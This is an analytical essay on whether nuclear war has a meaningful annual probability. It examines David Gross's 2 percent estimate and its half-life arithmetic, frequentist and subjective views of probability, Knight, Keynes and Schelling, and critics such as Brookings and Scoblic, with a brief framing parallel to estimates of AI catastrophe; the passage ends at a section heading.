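# The objection that nuclear war has no quantifiable probability, and the same objection to estimates of AI catastrophe

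## What an annual probability of nuclear war says

An annual probability of nuclear war is the chance that one begins in a given year. In 2026 the American physicist David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, put it at about 2 percent. He repeated the figure that summer at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, and the organisers headlined their 1 July press release with his conclusion that the half-life of our civilisation is 34 years. According to Gross, the annual probability was half as large at the end of the twentieth century.

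Some scholars of nuclear strategy reject every estimate of the annual probability of nuclear war. They argue that nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with one another, so there is no frequency for a percentage to describe. Risk analysts reply that a probability can express how strongly a person believes something, and that governments with nuclear arsenals already act on some view of the danger. The same dispute has arisen over AI catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control caused by AI. Some researchers give a percentage for it, while others, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, answer that such percentages are too unreliable to guide policy. Both sides use many of the arguments that strategists and risk analysts had already made about nuclear war.

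### From 2 percent to 34 years

Gross told Ghose in *The chances of you living 50 years are very small*, a Live Science interview, that his 2 percent was a crude estimate and not a rigorous one. He starts from 1 percent a year, a figure he attributes to serious experts of the last century. He doubles it because arms control treaties have lapsed, more countries have or want nuclear weapons, and nuclear-armed Russia is fighting a war in Europe. He does not explain why these changes should double the risk rather than raise it by half or multiply it by five.

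The 34-year figure follows from the 2 percent by arithmetic. If the chance of war in any year is p, the chance of avoiding war is 1 − p for one year and (1 − p)^n for n years in a row. The chance of at least one war in n years is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.02, this reaches one half when 0.98^n = 0.5, so n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.98, or about 34.3 years.

The table applies the formula to Gross's two figures and to two others. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a set of Harvard lecture slides, Bunn (2026) warns that even one chance in a thousand a year adds up over the long term. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* describes nuclear use before 2100 as almost certain if the annual probability is 5 percent.

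| Annual probability | Chance within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Years until the chance reaches one half | Mean wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 693 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 69 | 100 |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% | 34 | 50 |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | 14 | 20 |

The last two columns differ because the half-life is the median wait, while the mean wait is 1/p. At 2 percent a year, there is a 13 percent chance that a century passes without a nuclear war. Such long waits raise the mean to 50 years, while the median is 34.

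Gross and some of the journalists who interviewed him have confused the half-life with the mean. He gave Ghose an "expected lifetime" of about 35 years, which an editorial note in the interview wrongly explains as the average time until a war. In Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’* (2026), he said that a 1 percent annual risk implies a mean lifetime of 67 years for someone born today, and that at 2 percent the interviewer's two young sons could expect about 35. Both numbers are roughly half-lives. For a newborn who would otherwise live to 80 and would die in any nuclear war, the true mean at 2 percent is about 40 years, so the error is small. His remark to Ghose that her chances of living another 50 years are "very small" is further off, since by his own figure the chance of 50 years without a nuclear war is 36 percent.

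### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula applies only to a defined event, and reports of Gross's estimate differ on what that event is. Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war*, which reports a lecture he gave in Erlangen in March, correctly reads the half-life as an even chance within a little more than three decades, but gives the event as human extinction. Gross's 2 percent is for nuclear war, which is much more likely than extinction. *Nuclear weapons*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at 20 to 50 percent and the existential risk from nuclear war at around 0.01 percent, at least two thousand times lower.

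Even for nuclear wars that don't cause extinction, the estimated probability depends on how the war is defined. 80,000 Hours collected eight estimates made since 2000 and converted them to annual rates, which run from 0.28 to 2.21 percent. The estimates differ partly because forecasters disagree about the risk and partly because they are estimating different events. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus put the annual chance of a nuclear detonation as an act of war at 0.92 percent and that of a nuclear exchange at 0.28 percent. A single strike without a reply counts towards the first figure but presumably not the second.

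The formula also treats every year as equally dangerous, though the danger varies. Bunn recalls President Kennedy's guess that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war. A single year with that chance carries as much risk as twenty years at 2 percent. When the yearly chances vary, the chance of avoiding war over a period is found by multiplying together each year's chance of avoiding it, and a steady 2 percent can serve as a kind of average over calm years and crises. Applying that average to the next 34 years assumes that crises will remain about as frequent and as dangerous, which critics of nuclear estimates directly dispute. Gross does not assume a constant rate either, at least for the past, since he thinks the rate has doubled in some thirty years. His half-life is best read as the time it would take for the chance of war to reach 50 percent if nothing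 changes. He says as much in Scientific American, and adds that a rate of 0.1 percent would give us a few hundred years.

Independence between years is a less obvious requirement. Suppose a person cannot tell whether the true rate is 0.1 percent or 3.9 percent and thinks the two equally likely. This person's probability of war in the coming year is 2 percent, the same as Gross's. But each quiet year is some evidence for the lower rate, so the years are not independent for this person, and the chance of war reaches one half only after about 68 years, twice as long as if the rate were known to be 2 percent. *Cumulative probabilities for nuclear war* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, discusses similar calculations by the researcher Max Roser. It cautions readers not to take them as exact about independence, and treats them as a way of showing that cumulative risk matters.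 That point holds under any reasonable change to the assumptions.

### Deterrence

Any estimate of this risk includes a judgement about deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would do the attacker more harm than the attack would bring gain. When it works between two nuclear powers, it does so because each can keep enough weapons safe from a surprise attack to devastate the other afterwards, and each believes the other would do so. Roser, in Our World in Data's *Nuclear weapons*, calls this the balance of terror and explains that a false alarm can upset it, because several countries keep weapons ready to launch on warning and may retaliate within minutes. Bunn adds the risks of unauthorised use by field commanders, accidents during a crisis, and leaders who think that a limited nuclear strike would save them from defeat and that the enemy would not dare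 to respond in full. Gross argued at Lindau that mutual deterrence has no stable outcome with three nuclear powers, let alone the present nine. The absence of nuclear war since Britain became the third nuclear power in 1952 is some evidence against this, though for most of that time two arsenals were far larger than all the others.

### Two meanings of probability

On the frequency view, a probability is how often an event occurs in a long run of similar cases. The chance of rolling a six is one in six because sixes make up about a sixth of a long series of throws. According to an article in Mises Daily, published by a free-market economics institute, the economist Ludwig von Mises concluded from his brother's defence of this view that there are no probabilities in the frequency sense where trials cannot be repeated. If nuclear war in 2027 is a unique event, it has no frequency probability.

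Subjective, or Bayesian, probability is a person's degree of belief, bound by the rules of probability and revised on evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the classic way to measure it, through bets. A person's probability for an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Gross's price for a bet that pays one dollar if nuclear war happens this year is two cents. Nuclear war is an odd thing to bet on, because the winner may have no use for the money. The entry mentions a man who placed a bet during the 1999 solar eclipse that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. Its solution is to ask what price a person considers fair, whether or not anyone places the bet.

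Degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability because breaking them exposes a person to certain loss. Suppose someone prices a bet on accidental nuclear war at one cent, a bet on deliberate nuclear war at one cent, and a bet on either at three cents, with no overlap between the two kinds. An opponent can sell this person the combined bet for three cents, buy the two separate bets for two, and keep a cent whatever happens. Degrees of belief that don't allow such a guaranteed loss are called coherent. Coherence is a modest standard, since a person can meet it while putting the probability of nuclear war at 0.002 percent, 2 percent or 90 percent.

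The rest has to come from evidence, usually past cases. A reference class is the set of past cases with which one compares an event, and the base rate is how often the event occurred within that set. For nuclear war, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of class. The years from 1945 to 2025 include one in which a state attacked another with nuclear weapons, a base rate of a little over 1 percent. Excluding 1945, on the ground that Japan could not retaliate and deterrence did not apply, lowers the base rate to zero. Laplace's rule avoids the zero by assuming that after N trials without the event, the chance of it on the next is 1/(N + 2). For the eighty years since 1945, that gives 1/82, or about 1.2 percent. But the rule would give the same answer for any event that had not occurred in eighty years, whatever its causes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether one simple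 formula can work for all domains and events.

### Knight and Keynes on what cannot be calculated

Critics of such numbers often appeal to the American economist Frank Knight. His *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight 1921) distinguishes three kinds of probability. The odds on a die follow from general principles. The chance that a building burns down comes from records of many similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can use neither method, because too few situations are similar enough to his to form a group, so he must rely on an estimate. Knight used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group is known and "uncertainty" for the rest. Economists now call this unmeasurable kind Knightian uncertainty.

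Knight's text is less absolute than its reputation suggests. He insisted that people do judge the probability of unique cases, and even judge how far to trust those judgements. He thought insurable and unique cases differ in degree, since one can always form a class by accepting a loose enough standard of similarity. In the following chapter he proposes "subjective probability" as another name for uncertainty, and writes that for a decision about one isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. He doubted that sensible people often treat a case as wholly isolated, but allowed an exception for a decision that puts a person's whole fortune or life at stake. A decision that risks nuclear war looks very much like that exception. Knight therefore supports the view that nobody can calculate the probability of nuclear war from a table of cases, but his argument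 gives little reason to forbid estimates of it.

In *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending his book of the previous year, John Maynard Keynes (1937) distinguished what is uncertain in the everyday sense from what has no calculable probability. In his sense, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. His first example of something with no calculable probability was the prospect of a European war, which he listed alongside the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead. On such matters, he wrote, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". The war began two and a half years later, but this does not show that it had a high probability in early 1937, or that it had a probability at all.

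Keynes also said, in a passage his admirers quote less often, that the need to act compels people to behave as if they had calculated every advantage and disadvantage and multiplied each by its probability. He meant this as a criticism of economists who mistook the pretence for knowledge. Still, it poses a difficulty for a government with nuclear weapons, which must decide how many to keep and how quickly they can be fired, because each choice treats the danger as larger or smaller.

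### Meaningless, unknowable or harmful

The objection to a figure like Gross's can be any of three claims. People often treat them as one, although they need different answers.

One objection is that the number has no meaning, which follows from a strict frequency view of probability. If "2 percent" is meaningless for a unique event, so is "one in a million", and anyone who makes this objection cannot also complain that Gross's estimate is too high. No new evidence about missiles or crises could refute the objection, because it concerns what probability is. A reply has to argue that probability can mean something other than frequency.

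A person may grant all of that and still hold that the number is unknowable. They may accept that belief comes in degrees but think nobody has evidence good enough to favour an annual probability of 2 percent, which implies a half-life of 34 years, over 0.2 percent, which implies one of about 350. Keynes's passage supports this claim, though it is easy to quote him as if he had made the stronger one. To answer it, a defender of the estimate needs a method that narrows the range, or forecasters whose record gives some reason to trust them on a question like this, rather than a philosophical argument.

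The remaining objection is that a roughly correct figure can still do harm in policy. A small figure may make people complacent, and Gross complains in Scientific American that people shrug off 1 percent a year. A large one may do more harm, because striking first can look prudent if war is coming anyway. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, was certain that the United States and the Soviet Union would fight a nuclear war, and according to Scientific American he therefore urged an American first strike. We would need to know how officials use such numbers, and how they decide without them, to weigh this objection. Von Neumann's case does not settle that, because he was certain of war, and a colleague who asked him for a percentage might have made him defend his view.

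## The case that nuclear war has no usable probability

In October 2022, just after Russia annexed four regions of Ukraine and promised to defend them by every means available, commentators put the chance of nuclear war at 10 to 20 percent, 16.8 percent, or 20 to 25 percent. *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, a commentary published that month by the Washington research institute Brookings, rejects both these figures and the practice of producing them. It touches on most of the scholarly arguments against assigning probabilities to nuclear war, though other writers make several of them better.

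These arguments support three different objections. The first is that a probability of nuclear war is meaningless because there is no frequency to base it on. The second is that nobody can know the probability, because nuclear war would be novel and depend partly on people's choices, governments keep secrets, and insiders disagree. The third is that officials would misuse a figure.

### No frequency to count

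According to Brookings, Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, argued that nuclear strikes are too rare for anyone to calculate their frequency, so turning that frequency into a probability is meaningless. The statistician Stephen Woodcock made a similar argument to Newsweek. He said that the sample is far too small, since the only wartime uses were the two American strikes on Japan in 1945, and that nobody can repeat the situation the way one can repeat a coin flip.

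More cases would solve the problem of a small sample. After several centuries of rivalry between nuclear-armed states, a historian could divide the number of nuclear wars by the number of years to get an annual rate. But the crisis of 2022 cannot be repeated, so a strict frequentist must deny that it had any probability of leading to nuclear war, however many other crises there have been.

Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, and a count of zero fits almost any low rate. The chance of no nuclear war in the 76 years after the first Soviet test in 1949 is 22 percent if the risk is 2 percent a year, and 93 percent if it is 0.1 percent a year. The absence of war would not have been surprising at either rate, although one is twenty times the other.

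The objectors still judge the danger in words. In *A Russian Nuclear Strike on Ukraine Is Not a Threat*, Podvig (2022) wrote that such a strike was not yet a threat. Brookings allows analysts to make relative claims, for example that nuclear war is more likely than it was yesterday. Nobody derives such comparisons from a count of nuclear wars, so the people who make them already use likelihood to mean something other than frequency. They can still object that a percentage is more precise than the judgement behind it, but that objection concerns how much they know and doesn't show that the number is meaningless.

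### Knightian uncertainty

J. Peter Scoblic, a historian of American nuclear strategy at the think tank New America, put the objection about knowledge in Frank Knight's terms. In 2022 he reviewed a forecast by Samotsvety, a forecasting team that had estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear strike on London. Forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it for the case at hand. Scoblic argued that nuclear war has no base rate and that conventional wars are too different to supply one. He concluded that nuclear war "approaches true Knightian uncertainty".

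Without a base rate, a forecaster can start by treating all the possible outcomes as equally likely. Two of the forecasters gave an example with four outcomes: a one-off accident, a war contained in Ukraine, a war contained in Europe, and escalation to cities such as London. Someone completely ignorant would give each outcome 25 percent. Scoblic asked why containment should not be divided more finely, into a war confined to one battlefield, to one region, to Ukraine, or to Ukraine and its neighbours. With the accident and wider escalation, that makes six outcomes, and the chance of escalation falls to 17 percent although nobody has learned anything. The forecasters said that they were not completely ignorant, which is fair, but they would still be adjusting a starting point that depends on how they drew up the list.

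He also doubted that anyone could validate a model of nuclear risk, because there are no nuclear wars to check its results against. He asked the forecasters whether their methods had a track record on other rare events.

Scoblic quotes a still stronger statement from James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment who had studied nuclear weapons for more than fifteen years. Acton calls himself "a true believer in probabilistic forecasting", but he finds the probability of nuclear use "so uncertain, I can't even estimate the order of magnitude", meaning he can't estimate it to within a factor of ten. If Acton is right, nobody could detect the doubling from 1 to 2 percent that Gross's warning depends on.

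Neither man concludes that the question is unanswerable. Scoblic thinks that breaking the problem into pieces moves it closer to measurable risk, and he offered his own forecast, with heavy caveats. Some risk analysts largely agree that a precise estimate is out of reach. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras notes that existing estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war differ widely, and expects that further study could inform policy without ever determining the actual risk precisely.

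### Risk as an instrument of policy

Fear of nuclear war may make it less likely, unlike fear of an earthquake, because war would result at least partly from decisions by governments that are watching for it. Brookings argues that leaders who see the danger of escalation try to prevent it, so escalation that seems rapid may slow down. A forecast extrapolated from the early days of a crisis will not account for that response.

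In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described the opposite case, in which a government raises the danger on purpose. A government that threatens all-out nuclear war over a minor attack is threatening to destroy itself too, so the attacker may doubt that it would choose to do so. But the government can make a threat that leaves something to chance. It can put its forces on alert, send troops or start a limited war, any of which might escalate through a false alarm, a misreading or somebody's panic. This can deter even an attacker who doubts that anyone would choose all-out war, as long as the attacker believes that neither side fully controls what happens next and that backing down would reduce the danger.

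Schelling also worked out how large a risk such a threat needs. Suppose the attacker gains 1 by going ahead if no war follows, loses X if war follows, and gets 0 by holding back. If going ahead carries a probability π of war, its expected result is (1 − π) − πX, which is negative when π is greater than 1/(1 + X). If war would be 99 times as bad for the attacker as the prize is good, any risk above 1 percent should deter it. Some threats fail, perhaps because the attacker has misunderstood or can no longer stop, so the government making the threat should choose a risk only slightly above that minimum. If the threat fails with probability P, the chance of war is P times π. With a one-in-ten chance of failure and a 1 percent risk, that is one in a thousand.

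Under this model, an annual probability is hard to estimate. One government picks π according to what it thinks the other would lose, and P depends on how badly the two misread each other. An outside analyst would need to know both for every confrontation in the coming year, including those no government has yet thought of starting. Past crises are a poor guide because the people who ran them chose how much risk to take, and their successors may choose differently.

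Brookings comes close to saying that the probability does not exist. It denies that anyone in the Kremlin is turning a dial that objectively changes the probability of nuclear use. Schelling thought governments could do something very like turning such a dial. He compared Western forces in Europe to a row of trip wires, each of which might or might not set off a general war. The further an enemy advances across them, the higher the chance of war on any given day. But he insisted that a government cannot raise the risk just by announcing that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. It has to act in ways that leave everyone less sure of keeping control.

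The disagreement is partly about which kind of war is meant. Brookings discusses a deliberate decision by Vladimir Putin, while Schelling discusses a war that neither side chose. Accidents and false alarms are easier to describe in terms of chance than a president's decision is. But Schelling's theory requires leaders to perceive that the danger has risen or fallen, and he calls the odds "a matter of judgment", so his work is weak support for the view that such odds are meaningless. It does count against treating the annual probability as a constant, and against confidence in anyone's estimate of it.

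### What outsiders cannot see

Governments often make threats in public and show restraint in private. Russian leaders gain bargaining power when other countries believe that they might use nuclear weapons, so they have a reason to repeat the threat whether or not they mean it. Brookings argues that this biases outside estimates upward. Analysts raise their estimates with each new threat, even when the wording hasn't changed, and never see the private restraint that should lower them. American officials also withheld information. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that Washington had told Russia what the consequences of nuclear use would be but was careful about how it discussed them publicly.

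A later episode fits this description. Late in 2024, Russia launched a new nuclear-capable missile amid more nuclear rhetoric. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Russia had neither moved tactical nuclear weapons out of storage nor loosened its controls on them. The launch seemed to respond to an American decision on missiles for Ukraine, but General Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's armed forces, called his American counterpart to say that it had been planned long before that decision. Someone who knew only the public statements would have thought the danger greater than someone who also knew of the call. Still, the Bulletin's readers knew of the call by December, so restraint does not always stay hidden for long.

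Hidden facts can also be worse than the public ones. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, learned only in January 1992 that an American force invading Cuba might have met a nuclear attack. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 55*, an eyewitness account in The Nation, recalls that he turned pale when a Russian general told him so and asked the interpreters to confirm the translation. The Americans also did not know that a Soviet submarine near Cuba carried a nuclear torpedo, which one officer stopped two others from using. The secrecy argument therefore supports wide uncertainty in both directions, and gives little support to the claim that outsiders overestimate the danger. The ratchet also does not affect every forecaster. One who expects the Kremlin to make threats whether or not it intends to act has no reason to change an estimate when it makes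 another.

### Kennedy's odds and Bundy's

Even insiders disagreed about the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy put them at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in 100. Brookings cites these two estimates to show that people with the same information can reach wildly different figures, and that there is no way to decide between them. Others who worked on the crisis gave estimates in between. Paul Nitze, a Pentagon official, thought the chance was one in ten. *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes a passage in which Daniel Ellsberg, then a Pentagon consultant, judged it higher than that on the last day.

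The peaceful outcome did little to settle which estimate was right. Bundy's figure implied a 99 percent chance of a peaceful end, and Kennedy's implied a chance of between 50 and 67 percent, so the outcome favours Bundy's by a factor of only 1.5 to 2. For the evidence to favour it by twenty to one, five to eight such crises in a row would have to end peacefully, each independent of the others and with the same two estimates. Schelling made the same point with Russian roulette, where surviving one pull of the trigger is no reason to think the game safe. Rival estimates for a single crisis could in principle be tested this way, but the test is hardly possible in practice, and we should not want the crises it would require.

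Some of the gap between Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates may exist because they were estimating different things. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) reports Kennedy's figure as the odds of nuclear war "at one stage" of the crisis, which may mean its worst hours. The engineer Martin Hellman reports it as the odds of war, without the word nuclear. An American invasion of Cuba would have counted as war, and Kennedy might have thought one quite likely while agreeing with Bundy about the odds of nuclear war. Without a record of what each man had in mind, nobody can say how much they really disagreed. Any estimate given in conversation has this problem. A written definition would fix it, but we still wouldn't know which man was right.

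Brookings concludes from such disagreements that there is no way to form a combined estimate, even with teams of skilled forecasters, which it says also need a good base rate. Any two estimates can be averaged, but the average may not deserve more trust than the individual estimates when none of the people who supplied them has had any practice. Alain Enthoven, an economist at the RAND Corporation, made this point about inexperience when he told a senior Air Force officer, "General, I've fought just as many nuclear wars as you have."

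### Whether the risk adds up to certainty

Even people who accept an annual probability of nuclear war may object to compounding it over decades. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within ten years a mathematical certainty, but none occurred. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense, recalled the prediction in a column that the Taipei Times carried in 2022. He blamed the model behind such claims, which treats each year's risk as independent, like a coin flip. Human interactions are more like loaded dice, Nye wrote, because one throw can change the odds on the next. For example, nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had raised the risk in 1962 and frightened the American and Soviet governments into greater care.

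Even if the chance of nuclear war in one year depends on earlier years, the total chance over time can still reach certainty. Whether it does depends on how quickly the annual chance falls while peace lasts. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, analysed a model with a starting probability and an annual reduction. If the chance is p in the first year and each later year's chance is r times the one before, the chance that war never comes is the infinite product (1 − p)(1 − pr)(1 − pr²)…, which for small p is close to e^(−p/(1 − r)). If the annual chance starts at 2 percent and shrinks by 5 percent of itself each year, p/(1 − r) is 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, and the chance that a nuclear war ever happens is about 33 percent.

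Nye quotes a more hopeful example from Richard Garwin, the designer of the first hydrogen bomb. Garwin assumed an annual risk of 1 percent that falls by a fifth every year, which gives a total of 5 percent for all time. But Avenhaus and colleagues also found that the total still approaches certainty if the yearly reduction shrinks at a constant rate, because the annual risk then levels off above zero and keeps accumulating. The table compares these paths with a steady annual risk of 2 percent and with a risk that falls towards zero ever more slowly.

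| Path of the annual chance | War within 50 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% every year | 64% | 87% | Certain |
| 2%, falling by 5% a year | 31% | 33% | 33% |
| 1%, falling by 20% a year (Garwin) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2%, falling by 5% at first, with that reduction itself shrinking by 5% a year | 42% | 60% | Certain |
| 2% in year one, half of that in year two, a third in year three, and so on | 9% | 10% | Certain |

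On the last path, war is certain eventually, but the cumulative probability takes hundreds of trillions of years to reach one half. War can therefore be certain in the long run and still very unlikely over any period that people plan for. It can also have a total probability well below one, with almost all of the risk in the next few decades, as on the second path.

Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, defends the older view that nuclear deterrence cannot last indefinitely. He argues that any event with a non-zero probability over a finite period is all but inevitable given enough time, even if people cause it or partly control it. Every murder results from somebody's decision, yet we can be confident that a city with ten murders a year will have another within the decade unless something changes drastically. Airlines prevent most crashes by skill, but planes still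 occasionally crash. Rendall concedes that no historical frequency exists for nuclear war, but thinks theory and history support a rough estimate, closer to one in a hundred a year than one in a million.

Rendall's general premise is too strong. He cites Avenhaus and colleagues in support of it, but in their model the cumulative probability of war stays below certainty if the annual risk falls by the same proportion each year. The comparison with murder answers those who think that free decisions cannot show statistical regularity. It works less well against Nye, because a city's murderers mostly act independently of one another, whereas nuclear governments study each other's crises and sometimes change course after them. Rendall needs a reason to think that the annual risk will not keep falling.

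Garwin's path requires the annual chance of nuclear war to fall below one in seven million within fifty years, and to keep falling through every change of leader, weapon and alliance. The historical trend is disputed. Bundy believed that the chance of nuclear war had shrunk with each decade since the Second World War, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*. Since then, the United States and Russia have lost several treaties that made their forces more predictable to each other, including those on missile defence and intermediate-range missiles, and Scoblic thinks their relations have become less stable as a result. If the annual risk falls in some decades and rises in others, the cumulative risk will keep growing.

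Nye had also suggested, in a 1986 book, that over eight thousand years humankind may acquire worries other than nuclear war and may have colonies in space. Rendall answers that the record of the Cold War does not suggest we have nearly that long. Their positions are closer than they seem. Rendall predicts war only if nothing important changes, and hopes to make it unlikely enough over the next few centuries for politics or technology to remove the danger. Nye says that the right choices can reduce the probability. Nye's position is less consistent. He writes that we simply do not know the interdependent probabilities, but he evidently finds some estimates usable, since he infers from post-war history that the annual figure is not in the higher range and ends by saying that we can live moral lives with Garwin's 5 percent.

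### Numbers in the hands of officials

Benoît Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland, two scholars of nuclear politics, doubt that even a roughly correct estimate of the probability of nuclear war would help those who want disarmament. In *The false promise of nuclear risk reduction* (2024), they criticise a diplomatic programme under which states with and without nuclear weapons would work together to identify the ways a nuclear war might start and then block them. Their criticism covers more than annual probabilities, since diplomats can discuss risk without putting a figure on it.

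OUPblog's *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us* briefly sets out three problems with the programme. First, useful risk analysis would require more knowledge and foresight than anyone can attain in a field so secretive and so open to accident, and a mistake could lead policymakers into danger. Second, thinking in terms of risk breeds overconfidence, because it encourages officials to treat weapons, computers and frightened people as a system that good managers can control. Third, the idea of risk is so indeterminate that any side can exploit it. Governments and experts have invoked risk reduction to support deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, but also to support new weapons and a return to nuclear testing. As long as nobody can measure the risk, an analyst cannot show which of these positions is wrong.

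Deterrence makes that indeterminacy worse. If a deterrent threat works by leaving something to chance, as Schelling thought, a government that relies on it cannot want the risk to be zero. Nye describes a related "usability paradox", in which nuclear weapons must be usable enough to deter but not so usable that war becomes more likely. A government can therefore defend a more dangerous posture as safer by arguing that a little more risk today prevents a larger war later. Pelopidas and Egeland do not oppose hotlines, electronic locks on warheads or promises not to use nuclear weapons first, but they would rather people argued for such measures on openly moral grounds or from a general ethic of restraint.

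The charge of overconfidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that the risk cannot be measured. Pelopidas and Egeland hold that leading advocates of risk reduction have systematically underestimated the chances of disaster, while Brookings holds that analysts are likely to overestimate them. Each claim presupposes some view of how large the chances are. McNamara's discovery suggests that leaders had less control than they believed. Such evidence can support the charge of underestimation, but only because it is evidence about the danger. The argument from indeterminacy is stronger, though it applies to more than risk. Governments also say that new weapons serve peace, stability and even restraint, and moral language has not settled those disputes either.

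The size of an estimate can also mislead. Brookings suspects that some commentators in 2022 inflated their estimates to create urgency. Scoblic feared that low estimates would make officials complacent. Samotsvety had put the chance of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia at 0.067 percent a month, and an official who does not multiply that probability by what is at stake may turn to something else. He also disliked seeing the danger expressed in lost hours of productivity, which he said equated the apocalypse with the time lost to a short daily nap. In an article for CNN, Scoblic and Mandel (2022) observed that people tend to round very small probabilities down to zero, and can swing from unwarranted anxiety to unwarranted apathy. They still thought forecasts worth making, because a forecaster who lays out the steps to war can show leaders which steps they can control.

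This complaint depends heavily on the period the figure covers. A chance of 0.067 percent a month is 0.8 percent a year or, if it stays constant, 33 percent over fifty years. The same estimate can therefore look negligible or alarming. Rendall wants experts to stress the long run because he thinks governments neglect a danger that will probably not arrive during their term of office. But the longer figure holds only if the risk does not fall, and Nye objects that nobody knows whether it will.

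## The reply that probability measures belief, not frequency

The claim that a probability of nuclear war is meaningless depends on the idea that every probability describes a frequency. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, rejected that idea independently in the 1920s and 1930s. Both treated probability as a person's degree of belief, revealed by the bets that person would accept. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage developed this approach into a general theory of decision.

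On this view, an unrepeatable event can have a probability. Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* quotes a 1974 preface in which de Finetti wrote that it makes no difference whether we are uncertain about an unforeseeable future or an unnoticed past. When a juror is 90 percent sure of a defendant's guilt, the figure measures the juror's confidence, not how often the defendant committed the crime. Calling two trials repetitions of each other is itself a judgement because, as *On the Logical Structure of de Finetti's Notion of Event* points out, we never know all the conditions of an experiment.

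### What a choice between gambles reveals

Suppose that in October 2022 someone can choose between two free tickets. The first pays £100 if Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. The second pays £100 if a ball drawn at random from a bag of 100 is red. She would prefer the first ticket if the bag held only two red balls, and the second if it held sixty. At some number in between, she would not care which ticket she got. If that number is sixteen, her probability is 16 percent, the estimate that the forecasting team Samotsvety (2022) published that month. She has not counted any past cases to reach it. She could also reasonably expect to collect her winnings, which is not true of a bet on all-out war.

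Her choices reveal a probability only if they are consistent with each other, and people's choices often are not. Jeffrey Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed nearly 2,000 military and civilian security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. He asked some of them for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110 percent on average. A person who held both beliefs would pay $1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay a dollar, and so would lose ten cents whichever belief was right. Different officials answered each version, so the inconsistency was in the group's answers and not necessarily in any one official's beliefs.

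De Finetti called beliefs open to a sure loss of this kind incoherent. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny separately proved that beliefs which obey the rules of probability are never open to such a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists several objections. An incoherent person can refuse to bet, or may never meet anyone clever enough to exploit her. A careless bookmaker might take the wrong side of the bets and hand her a sure gain. These objections succeed if the argument is a warning about losing money, but Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. In the officials' case, the pair of tickets is worth a dollar, and someone whose separate prices for the tickets add up to $1.10 has put two values on the same thing.

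The betting argument therefore gives "2 percent a year" a definite meaning, and it means Gross must also accept other figures, such as a 98 percent chance of a year without nuclear war. Friedman, who defends such numbers, concedes in an earlier book that leaders can use rational choice theory to decide how to act on their beliefs, but not to form them.

### Why fifty-fifty is not a neutral answer

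Some people say that an unprecedented event has no meaningful probability, and that its chance must therefore be 50/50. In a guest post on Econlib, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours suggested asking them for the chance of a single total nuclear war in the next hundred years, the chance of one in the hundred years after that, and the chance of at least one in the whole two hundred. Someone who thinks ignorance means 50/50 has to give that answer all three times, which Wiblin calls an internal contradiction.

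The three answers give each century a 50 percent chance of war, and also give a 50 percent chance of war at some point in the two. They are compatible only if war must come in both centuries or in neither, a bizarre assumption because a century of peace would then guarantee another. If the two centuries were independent, the third answer would be 75 percent.

The test shows that a person's answers about nuclear war constrain one another, so they cannot all be arbitrary. Passing it doesn't make any of the answers right, because someone who answers 1 percent, 1 percent and about 2 percent also passes. A sceptic who declines to answer passes too, but one who says 50/50 has given an estimate. Spread evenly over a century, it amounts to an annual probability of 0.7 percent, about a third of Gross's.

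### Unknown odds

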